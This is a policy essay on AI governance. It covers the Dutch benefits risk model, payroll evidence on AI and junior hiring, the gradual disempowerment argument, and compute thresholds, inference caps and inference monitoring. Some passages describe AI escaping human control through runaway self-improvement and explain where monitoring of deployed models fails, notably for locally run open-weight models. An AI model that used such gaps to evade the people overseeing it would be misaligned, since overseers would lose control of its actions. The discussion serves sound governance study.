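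| Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Adopted its data protection assessment in March 2021, after abandoning the model |
| Explain the system's role to people affected by a decision, if they ask | Left caseworkers unable to explain why they were checking a claim |

This is the best answer to the claim that the Act deals only with frontier training runs, but the duties take effect late. The Digital Omnibus delayed them until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. As adopted in 2024, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems already in use. Until then, the GDPR remains the main protection against a similar model in a benefits office.

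The rules on uses also apply to each system separately. Suppose a ministry buys one tool to select claims for checks, another to draft its letters, a third to sort complaints and a fourth to summarise objections. The first is clearly high-risk and the letter-writing tool probably is not, but all four could be lawful. Together they might leave a handful of officials dealing with a million citizens, and no provision requires anyone to assess their combined effect. The duty of human oversight requires a competent person with the authority to overrule the system, but it sets no limit on how many decisions that person supervises.

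The Dutch risk scores were meant for finding mistakes in forms, but Toeslagen came to use them as a general mark of suspicion. It passed them to its fraud teams, used them to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, and consulted them in its own inquiries after tips about terrorist financing. The accounting firm PwC later found that sharing scores with outside partners had not directly led to cuts in benefits. The department did not tell parliament about these wider uses until the press asked.

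### Whether the case supports gradual disempowerment

The case is weak evidence that people lose influence because institutions stop needing them. People made the rules and decided every selected claim, and nothing about the model made it hard to abolish. The institutions that should have intervened eventually did, though slowly and after much harm. Reporters exposed the practice, members of parliament forced the release of the model's documents, the highest administrative court changed its case law, and the cabinet fell.

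A sceptic can add that a state can treat people harshly without AI. The department selected other childcare claims for checks by the size of the benefit alone, and caseworkers sent those parents even fewer reminders. An unbiased model or a random draw would have subjected different families to the same rules. The AI Act would have made the selection of families fairer but would not have changed the repayment rules.

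The case would support Kulveit et al. only if the state had needed fewer people to deal with resistance to the system. The department ended the monthly runs in November 2019 because the same caseworkers could not both check new claims and answer the flood of objections. Angry parents had slowed the system just by taking up officials' time. If software had read the objections and drafted the replies, the department could have continued with both.

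The department was already moving partly in that direction. It aimed to handle 95% of applications and changes without any staff involvement, and the model selected which of the rest a person would review. Caseworkers saw single files without reasons, so they were badly placed to notice that the same kind of family kept appearing, although the nursery in Almere noticed at once. Toeslagen seems to have learned from this. When it tested a replacement on 500 rent claims in 2021, caseworkers knew why they had been given a file and told the applicant.

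The harm would also have to be spread too thinly for any nursery or newspaper to see a pattern, for instance if dozens of agencies each refused slightly more people for slightly different reasons. And the politicians and judges who corrected the department would have to have less reason to care, because the state no longer depended on its citizens' work and taxes. Neither was true of the Netherlands in 2019.

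## Young workers in occupations exposed to AI

The Dutch benefits office's risk model is weak evidence for gradual disempowerment, largely because the office still needed its caseworkers. The argument depends on institutions needing fewer people because AI does the work. If that has started, it may show up in hiring. Economists have focused most on American workers in their early twenties, who often do the routine office tasks that language models handle well.

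*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks young workers in occupations exposed to AI, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ over 26 million American workers. The study first appeared in August 2025 and was updated in August 2026.

### The 19% gap

The sample covers firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, and the researchers fill in those they can from the same worker's records in other months.

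Brynjolfsson and colleagues identify the occupations AI could affect most using scores that a team led by OpenAI researchers calculated in 2023. Human and AI raters went through a US government list of the tasks in each occupation and counted a task as "exposed" if a tool built on a language model would at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. An occupation's score reflects how many of its tasks are exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide the occupations into five groups by score and compare young workers in the two most exposed groups with people of the same age in the other three.

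Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. Employment of this age group in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. In July 2025, this gap was 15%.

The 19% measures how far one group has fallen behind another, so it overstates how many young people are out of work. Of every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the rest. By June 2026, the figures were about 51 and 47, a total of 98. Employment across all ages rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers show no similar gap.

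The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay has hardly diverged, although ADP's figures omit bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these figures as descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. Other things also changed after 2021, including interest rates. In a 2026 critique, Iscenko and Curto Millet argued that the diagnosis in an earlier version of the study was flawed, and the August update tests the effect of rising interest rates partly at their suggestion. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers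 aged 22 to 25, after adjusting for each rival explanation. The intervals are based on the researchers' published standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Difference in percentage points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −19 to 1 |
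| All three | −8.0 | −19 to 3 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, but adjusting for education halves it. Graduates may have done badly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the adjusted figure is closer to the truth. Or AI may be best at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The paper treats the two figures as the ends of a range.

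Employment of young people in the exposed occupations also followed an unusual path during the pandemic, rising sharply relative to other occupations until mid-2020 and then falling back. If the fall had only reversed that rise, it should have stopped at the old level, which it reached by November 2022. Employment instead fell about 17 points further.

ADP's clients are larger than average and more of their employees work in exposed occupations, so they are not a cross-section of the economy. In the American Community Survey, a government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, against 13.2 in the ADP data. The two sources give closely matching results for professional, information and financial services. Their results differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows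 young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed jobs, though a change in the survey's weights explains part of this. If the state were coming to need fewer people, officials would be replacing staff in public administration, but the two sources' results for that sector differ even in direction.

### Remote work

The strongest rival explanation is the move to working from home, proposed by Lambert and Schindler (2026) in *The Broken Ladder*. They use 243 million records of new hires, taken mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to junior workers has fallen roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. The occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and accounting, are also mostly those that moved to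 working from home. The rank correlation between the two kinds of exposure is 0.77, so a study that includes only one may attribute the other's effect to it.

They explain why remote work could hurt beginners with a small model of what a junior worker is worth to a firm. Slightly simplified:

V_J = (net output − wage + λ × V_S) / (r + λ + δ)

V_J is the value of a junior, V_S is the value of a senior, λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, r is the firm's discount rate, and δ is the rate at which juniors leave. Net output is what the junior produces minus the cost of the senior's supervision time. Remote work lowers net output by making supervision more costly, and it lowers λ by slowing learning. Both effects reduce V_J. AI that did the junior's tasks cheaply would also lower the value of that net output, so a fall in junior hiring would look much the same whether remote work or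 AI caused it.

To distinguish the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler estimate them separately and then together. In the separate estimates, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure to AI goes with a fall of 1.34 points in the junior share of hires after 2022, and the same increase in exposure to remote work goes with a fall of 1.69 points. When both are included, the fall associated with remote work is still 1.42 points, but the fall associated with AI is only 0.41. In the advertisements, the AI effect changes sign. Lambert and Schindler also found that employers that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later shifted towards experienced staff.

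The timing of the fall in junior hiring is also evidence against AI as its cause. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring in the data he discusses started to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. The Daily Upside reports an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic.

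Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap they found narrows only from 17.9 points to 15.2 after adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. They also find slower growth for young people in exposed occupations that cannot easily be done from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They attribute the disagreement to the data, since they use payrolls and define juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler rely mostly on résumés and define juniors by position and work history.

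Neither team can settle this, because both infer AI use from a person's occupation. Lambert and Schindler could observe which employers offered remote work, but had no comparable record of which used AI. They do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market, and their data end in 2025. The two causes, remote work and AI, may also be linked. Deming argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine pieces that machines could read, which made the work easier to hand to AI later.

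The exposure scores also have weaknesses. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that the scores describe what a language model could do in early 2023, on a list of American tasks. They cite a team that repeated the scoring with three newer models and got average exposures that differed 3.6-fold between raters. The payroll results do look similar under five other exposure measures, which is somewhat reassuring.

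### Employers that actually use AI

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked representative surveys of who uses AI at work to Denmark's administrative employment records, so they did not have to infer AI use from occupations. According to Lambert and Schindler's summary, the study found little effect on earnings or hours worked two years after ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard used the 2023 scores only to choose which occupations to follow, and Lund and colleagues note that this limited them to occupations with a clean match between the American and international classifications.

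This is better evidence about AI than an exposure score, and I would give it more weight than the payroll study for the people it measures. But earnings and hours are a poor guide to what happens to people who weren't hired, and the change in the American data is in hiring. Two years after ChatGPT's release was also early to look for effects, since the American gap widened by four points between July 2025 and June 2026.

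In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Humlum also cited a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp, a financial software company, and Revelio Labs, which supplies workforce data. In the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level staff grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. This growth is hard to explain if AI simply replaces entry-level workers. However, growing firms may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this kind of selection as a reason for caution when comparing adopters with other firms.

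AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office occupations, by anywhere from a trivial amount to most of the 19%. There is no sign yet that AI has reduced total employment.

### Which models employers use

What these findings mean for a compute threshold depends on whether employers use models trained above or below 10^25 FLOP, which none of the studies records. ADP removes the names of its client firms, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot match the firms with data on the AI they buy. The University of Warwick's announcement of Lambert and Schindler's results, *New research shows that remote work, not AI*, calls detailed data on workplace adoption the priority for future research.

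The first of three indirect clues is capability. The raters of 2023 judged what a tool built on a model like GPT-4 could do. GPT-4 was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but DeepSeek has since come close to GPT-4's successors with a third of that amount. Models below that threshold can therefore now do the tasks that make an occupation count as exposed. Any effect AI had on hiring between ChatGPT's launch and GPT-4's release would also have come from models below the threshold.

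Spending suggests that heavy users of AI rely on models above the training-compute threshold, but it exaggerates the role of expensive models. Humlum told NPR that the heavy users are firms paying a lot of money to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies' leading models are almost certainly above the threshold. But answering a customer letter with DeepSeek's V4-Flash costs about a twelfth as much as with V4-Pro, so a firm that sent ten letters to Flash for every one it sent to Pro would do 91% of the work on the cheaper model while spending less than half its money there. A firm that ran Flash on its own machines would not appear in a vendor's sales at all.

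However, both models cost so little compared with a salary that a firm replacing staff has little reason to look for the cheaper one. Large developers also sell small models, so even knowing that a firm has a contract with OpenAI is not enough to tell whether the model doing the work is above the training-compute threshold.

Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people bring to its model Claude, sorted by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched this index to the payroll data. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. In an occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 points less. There was no such decline in occupations where users mostly work with Claude, and workers over 40 did slightly better there than elsewhere.

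The index covers the customers of a single company, and the early release behind the main results covers only its consumer app. It is still the most useful of the three clues here. The analysis does not separate Claude's larger versions from its smaller ones, but people in both kinds of occupation were using the same family of models. If the pattern is real, the difference between occupations where young people fared worse and those where they did not came mostly from how people used Claude, which training compute does not measure.

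### Two readings for the threshold

If cheap models below the training-compute threshold turn out to account for most of the replacement of young workers, the threshold would leave a gap that the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses would do little to fill. Those rules cover software that sorts job applications, but not an employer's decision not to advertise a job.

If the work goes mainly to models above the compute threshold, the threshold covers the relevant models, but the gap in developers' duties remains. A developer could even use the exposure scores to argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and so falls outside the Act's definition of systemic risk. A model could already speed up the exposed tasks in early 2023, and many smaller models can do them now, even if every employer in the data is paying for a frontier model.

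On the second reading, a regulator does gain information. Anthropic can tell when users hand over a task because the requests pass through its servers, and the AI Office could in principle ask a large developer for such figures. Nobody can collect them for an open-weight model that companies run privately. So a threshold that misses models trained with little compute would also miss the systems whose use is hardest to observe.

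My guess is that the second reading fits the years up to 2026 better, since most firms began with products from large American developers. This guess becomes less reliable each year as equally good small models get cheaper.

### From lost jobs to lost influence

A fall in hiring is not yet a loss of influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, connect the two partly through tax. They argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Spelled out, the route is:

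1. Employers need fewer workers because AI does the work.
2. Workers as a whole earn a smaller share of national income.
3. Governments come to rely on taxing AI profits instead of wages.
4. Governments that no longer depend on what their citizens earn have less reason to listen to them.

The first step rests on the contested evidence above, and any effect is small. If the whole 19% gap were due to AI, the exposed occupations would be short of about 12 young workers for every 100 workers aged 22 to 25. That age group makes up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so the shortfall would be at most about 1.2% of the sample's jobs, and a smaller share of its wages because beginners earn less. Subtracting those who found work in other occupations would reduce it further.

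There is hardly any evidence for the second step. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. One study that Lambert and Schindler cite found that starting pay for junior jobs fell by 6.3% in exposed firms, but the ADP data show no clear link between exposure and young recruits' pay. The third step has not happened anywhere as a result of AI. Proposals to tax the tokens that AI systems process would bring it about on purpose, to replace lost revenue.

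The fourth step is a theory about how states behave. The usual comparison is with oil-rich states that barely tax their citizens, though political scientists disagree about whether oil money itself makes governments less democratic. Pensioners are a fair counterexample, because they earn no wages, yet governments in rich democracies are very careful not to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and nobody has seen what happens when that dependence ends. This is true, but it also means that the argument's most important step has the least evidence.

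The loss of junior jobs could also reduce human influence more directly than through taxes, because junior jobs are where people learn to do senior ones. If firms stop hiring beginners now, in fifteen years they will have fewer experienced people who can tell when an AI system is wrong. A rule that a competent person must be able to overrule the system depends on having such people. Lambert and Schindler make the point about experience and productivity but do not mention disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which employers and students who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the skill, making the takeover more likely. The payroll data fit this mechanism better than the one through taxes, since beginners are losing ground while experienced workers are not. But the data would fit equally well if remote work, rather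 than AI, were the cause.

### Whether people would let it happen

A critic can accept every step of the argument and still object that societies resist losing power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August, raises this objection to Kulveit and colleagues and to a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He thinks that both take a useful step by including politics, culture and the economy, but that they lack a worked-out account of how people would respond. In his reading, they include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He finds this implausible given how often people have organised against new technologies or redirected them.

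In his account, people's actions depend less on what AI objectively does than on how they interpret it. He uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. In the same way, the expectation of advanced AI could set off mobilisation, conflict or abrupt policy changes well before the technology arrives. He thinks that the worst disruptions may come from the social reaction, and that serious conflict is more likely than gradual scenarios imply.

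Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They argue that people would "not necessarily" notice and coordinate to stop the process, and they expect opposition to fail for two reasons. Companies that gain from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to turn both the state and public opinion against protecting jobs, and a firm or government that held out would fall behind competitors that did not.

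This is a reason to expect opposition to be difficult, but it doesn't explain when opposition succeeds. Jedlička asks for that explanation, and he is right that the paper gives little detail. The Dutch benefits scandal is a small example of the feedback he has in mind, though the feedback worked partly because the department still needed its caseworkers.

The labour data bear on this disagreement in a way that neither paper discusses. Unlike a mass layoff, a fall in job advertisements gives people no date, company or group of colleagues to organise around, and the young people affected mostly do not know which jobs they would have had. If AI is the cause, it has so far affected jobs in the way least likely to provoke the reaction Jedlička expects. Experienced workers in the same occupations still have their jobs, however, and nothing in the data suggests that they have lost the power to strike.

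## A proposed cap on the compute used to run a system

A regulator cannot tell from a model's training compute how much employers run it, and a model takes over work only when someone runs it. One possible solution is to also regulate inference compute, the compute used to run a model. Researchers have estimated how much inference compute adds to a model's abilities, and one writer has proposed a legal limit on how fast a system may compute.

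### Running a model for longer

A user can use more compute on a question long after training has ended. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best, as the small model in the persuasion experiments did with its dozen drafts. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's score on a difficult mathematics test rose with both extra training and extra compute per question. Around the same time, unnamed employees of leading companies told reporters that pre-training runs much larger than GPT-4's had brought only modest gains. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) considered what would follow if developers put most of their additional compute into inference.

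Ord cites research on the exchange rate between the two. Ten times more inference on a task often improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. He turns this into a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the factor of 0.7 makes ten times more inference worth about five times more pre-training. Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, that gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute, which is four orders of magnitude:

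24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

Ord rounds 10^26.8 FLOP (about 6 × 10^26) up to 10^27. This does not affect his point, since both figures are above the EU's threshold and the revoked American one. The exchange rate matters more, as the table shows for the same model.

| Value of each order of magnitude of inference | Effective compute with 10,000 times the inference | Extra inference needed to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP |
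|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^26 FLOP | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 27-fold |
| 1 | 10^28 FLOP | 10-fold |

DeepSeek-V3 is closer to the threshold. At a rate of 0.7, it would need only about five times the usual inference compute to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

The rule fails beyond a certain point, because many techniques stop improving the answer however much compute the user adds. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the revised version Ord published in October 2025, puts this plateau at "a few orders of magnitude" in many cases. His 10,000-fold example is therefore near or past the limit for many methods, though he expects developers to keep raising the limit. Longer running helps most on tasks where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that would take a person a long time.

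Answering a routine letter is neither kind of work. If V4-Flash used 10,000 times as much compute for each reply, the replies would hardly be better, but the price of each would rise from about a hundredth of a cent to $1.40. A clerk who earns $20 an hour and answers fourteen letters an hour costs the same per letter.

Running models for longer lets those below the training threshold do harder jobs, which could speed the gradual loss of human influence, but it also makes those jobs more expensive to automate, which could slow it. Ord expects that the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people for a while. He also points out that a hundredfold increase in inference per task would let a company's chips serve only 1% as many tasks at once.

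Researchers disagree about how long that brake would last. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will require users to pay for much longer reasoning. A newsletter article in reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), objects that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. Epoch AI is probably right about routine office skills, given how quickly algorithmic efficiency has improved, in which case the brake would last a few years at most.

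Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, point out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that compute per task has grown partly because people now give models larger tasks. Figures for compute per task do not show whether a model has taken over more work, such as handling the whole complaint from the first letter to the refund, or is only spending longer on the same letter.

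### A threshold that depends on use

If inference adds to capability, a regulator could count inference compute towards the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which has the same form as Ord's rule.

Ord thinks such a threshold would face serious problems. The present thresholds are meant to separate models that could be dangerous from models that could not, so they regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If inference counted, a model's legal status would depend on who was running it and for how long. A student who asked DeepSeek's V3 a quick question would be using an unregulated model, while a laboratory that ran the same model five times longer on each question would be using a regulated one. DeepSeek would have acted the same way in both cases and would not know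 about either, so the regulatory duties could hardly fall on it.

That argument is good where the purpose is to test a model before its release. It is much weaker for gradual disempowerment, which depends on use from the start, so a legal status that changed with use would be an improvement. The combined formula is weak because it measures the compute behind a single answer, so a system gets the same score whether a ministry asks it for one answer or ten million. The Dutch risk model would score next to nothing even if every benefits office in Europe relied on it.

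Ord proposes a fix that would still regulate models themselves. The threshold would cover all models pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to benefit from long inference. R1 and V4-Flash would both meet the second condition. This would close part of the coverage gap with little burden on small developers, though Ord concedes that it makes the rule more complicated and the boundary less clear. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the persuasion experiments, at 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, would still fall below the lower figure.

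Another possibility is to count everything a model computes over its lifetime. Ord gives a formula for this, leaving out the exact coefficients:

total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions people ask, and I the number of tokens in each answer. His rough values for a model like GPT-4 are 10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. With these values, deployment has used more compute than pre-training once people have asked about ten billion questions. If each answer took 10,000 times more tokens, this would happen after about a million questions.

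A threshold on lifetime compute would therefore apply much sooner to a model that reasons at great length for a few customers than to one that writes short letters, which take little compute, for half the insurers in a country. This is the wrong order for addressing gradual disempowerment, because the second model does more of the work that people used to do.

### Aguirre's two caps

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes hard limits on compute instead of a threshold that triggers duties. The total compute used to produce any AI output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. By Aguirre's rough conversion, the reporting threshold for speed corresponds to about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so the speed cap corresponds to about 100,000 chips.

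His accounting is stricter than the EU's. To find the compute behind an output, an auditor traces every calculation that could have changed it, including training, data preparation and the work of other models. The trace stops where a person has significantly changed the input. A distilled model's total therefore includes its teacher's training compute. Under the EU's guidelines, a small model trained partly on text generated by another company's model, which was itself trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, could count as only 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Aguirre would count about 5.2 × 10^25, five times the reporting line and a twentieth of the cap.

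Counting a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total would remove one of the main reasons why capable systems fall below the EU's threshold. It would also be hard to apply consistently. On a strict reading, V3's total would have to include the training compute of the OpenAI models whose answers appeared in the web pages it was trained on, and almost any model trained on the recent web would have the same problem. Auditors would need to know which pages a machine had written and how much a person had changed them.

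Aguirre proposed the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI that improves itself until it far exceeds people and escapes their control. The cap on total compute limits how capable a system can become, while the cap on the rate of computation limits how much faster it can work than the people supervising it. To explain the need for a speed limit, he asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. He argues that nobody could stay in charge of a system that was both that much faster and more intelligent.

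Aguirre does not present the caps as a remedy for slower changes such as gradual disempowerment, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not preventing it. He calls a compute limit a "somewhat blunt tool" and says that, unless it is quite low, it is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He expects a very large AI industry to continue under the caps, with companies focusing on smaller and more specialised models, including many of the systems that could replace office staff.

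Aguirre does worry about the loss of influence, but he addresses it by means other than the compute cap. Some of his safety requirements depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is. Before anyone could deploy a system strong in two of these traits, it would need independent audits and a safety case, which is a documented argument that its risks are acceptable. An office agent built on V4-Flash might well meet that condition. A scorecard like the Dutch one would be weak in all three traits and have no requirements. Aguirre also wants AI to remain a tool, with people closely involved in what it does and no important decisions handed over to it. That principle directly concerns human influence and doesn't depend on a numerical limit. His economic proposals include public ownership of large stakes in AI companies, with dividends for citizens. Dividends would replace lost income,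 but people would still lose the influence that comes from being needed.

### How much one capped system could do

Suppose a model needs 10^12 FLOP to produce a token and writes 50 tokens a second in each conversation, several times faster than most people read. One conversation then uses:

10^12 × 50 = 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s

At the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, one system could hold 10^20 / (5 × 10^13) = 2 million conversations at once.

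That example is conservative because, at two operations per active parameter, a model that needs 10^12 FLOP per token has 500 billion active parameters, ten times as many as V4-Pro. Smaller models leave far more room under the cap.

| Model | FLOP per token | FLOP/s per conversation | Conversations at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10^12 | 5 × 10^13 | 2 million |
| V4-Pro | 9.8 × 10^10 | 4.9 × 10^12 | 20 million |
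| V4-Flash | 2.6 × 10^10 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 77 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^11 | 125 million |

These figures leave out the compute for reading the user's messages, but they are good enough for the comparison. A government that replaced a million officials with a million continuous conversations would use half the cap with the example model and just over 1% with V4-Flash.

The cap also applies to each system separately, so it limits the speed of each system but not the number of systems or their total compute. A company whose system reached 10^20 FLOP/s could start a second one in another data centre. If the cap were halved, the company could get the same total compute from four systems. Splitting work between systems hinders computations whose parts must constantly exchange results, which are the kind Aguirre wants to slow down. It doesn't hinder the processing of customer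 letters, benefit claims or job applications, since the reply to one person rarely depends on the reply to another.

His definition of speed may make the cap looser still. He defines it as the compute used to produce the next output in a series, divided by the time since the last output. If each conversation is its own series, it runs at a two-millionth of the cap in the example, and a single data centre could run any number of them. But he also says that a model running steadily has approximately the speed of its whole cluster, which would add the conversations together. The government with a million conversations on V4-Flash would have to report only under this second reading, which puts its cluster at 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, slightly above the reporting line. No single conversation would come near the line, and neither would any of ten agencies that each ran a tenth of them.

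The stricter reading would still allow a great many agents. An October 2026 report by Jason Li, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, contains an estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. If each agent used as much compute as a conversation in the example, 17 to 86 systems could run all the frontier-model agents, with each system staying under the cap. Limiting the number of agents would require a cap on the total across a whole economy.

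### What an authority could observe

Any rule about inference requires someone to measure inference. In a September 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of AI models, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial technology in use | 15 | Token counts for each request, customer identity, limits on request rates, suspension of access |
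| Two to three years away | 2 | Proof that a model ran inside a protected area of a chip |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy use for each request |

The fifteen are less complete than the label suggests, because the technology a provider already has would need further work before an authority could rely on the results. Ansari assigned the ratings himself. A second person checked seven, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

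Inference is nevertheless fairly easy to observe where a large company runs the model. Providers count tokens for billing, and they count reasoning tokens separately from the visible answer, so they could supply the inference half of Ord's formula for a given task. An authority could ask for yearly totals by customer and see which employers' use had grown most. It would have to ask in advance, because replacing a department's staff can take years and OpenAI, for example, keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days by default. Outsiders can estimate broader totals even if companies have no duty to report. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the compute that leading developers use for research, training and inference.

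Providers also limit how much each customer can use, and Ansari suggests that regulators could adjust these limits to control how much inference a customer runs. A limit per customer would address the problem more directly than Aguirre's limit per system, because it would apply to the employer. Providers set the current limits for billing and to prevent abuse, and the limits are high. In May 2026, Anthropic's highest published tier allowed 4,000 requests a minute, enough for a company to have Claude answer a million letters in a little over four hours.

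The coverage is much weaker where the company that deploys a model also runs it. Ansari tests the mechanisms against uncooperative users, developers and deployers with different resources. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a state that runs its own machines, and seventeen are inadequate, because most work only through the provider's platform. For the same reason, most would not cover a ministry that downloads V4-Flash and runs it on its own servers, even if the ministry is not trying to avoid oversight. Ansari finds no shared means of monitoring an open-weight model on a local machine.

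Heavy use of inference could reduce this problem because it may push users towards cloud companies, which could check who their customers are. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* makes this point, but also describes a shift towards smaller, distilled models that run on local hardware. An authority would then see more of the most demanding work than of routine office work, which small models can do and which employers seem most likely to hand over to AI.

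Ansari's fallback for local models is to govern the chips. In a companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), he notes that monitors can now tell training from inference by their computational patterns, but that this may become harder as the two grow more alike. Aguirre would build the controls into the hardware, so that a chip could meter its own use and stop unless a remote authority renewed its permission. He would require this permission only for clusters that can reach 10^18 FLOP/s, partly so that few companies are affected.

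An office needs much less than that. Reading and answering a million letters a year with V4-Flash takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 running at a third of its rated speed could do that arithmetic in a day and a half, although the model's parameters would probably need the memory of several chips. To cover that office, the authority would have to meter machines as small as the company's own server.

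Metering at that scale would also be far more intrusive. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications, and considers it unsettled whether privacy law would allow monitoring detailed enough to be effective. Recording only each customer's total would reveal less, but it would not show what the requests were for. On the other hand, he notes that many countries have no large training clusters to regulate, so rules on deployment are their only real leverage over AI. For them, a threshold on training compute regulates other countries' companies, whereas their own ministries and employers decide how many people a model replaces.

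## Counting the compute and tokens of a whole economy

A cap on each system does not limit how many systems a country runs. An authority could instead add up all the compute or tokens that the country uses to run AI. Of the compute-based measures, this total comes closest to what gradual disempowerment depends on, because it includes small systems and grows with deployment. Its usefulness depends on who could supply the figures and how closely those figures track the decisions that people stop making.

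### What anyone can count today

Chipmakers do not consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell, so researchers estimate sales from financial reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every type of chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that roughly 12 to 16 million were running. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s. If the running chips averaged a third of that, as DeepSeek's did when training V3, they would perform 1.3 to 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, equivalent to 13,000 to 17,000 training runs at the EU's threshold.

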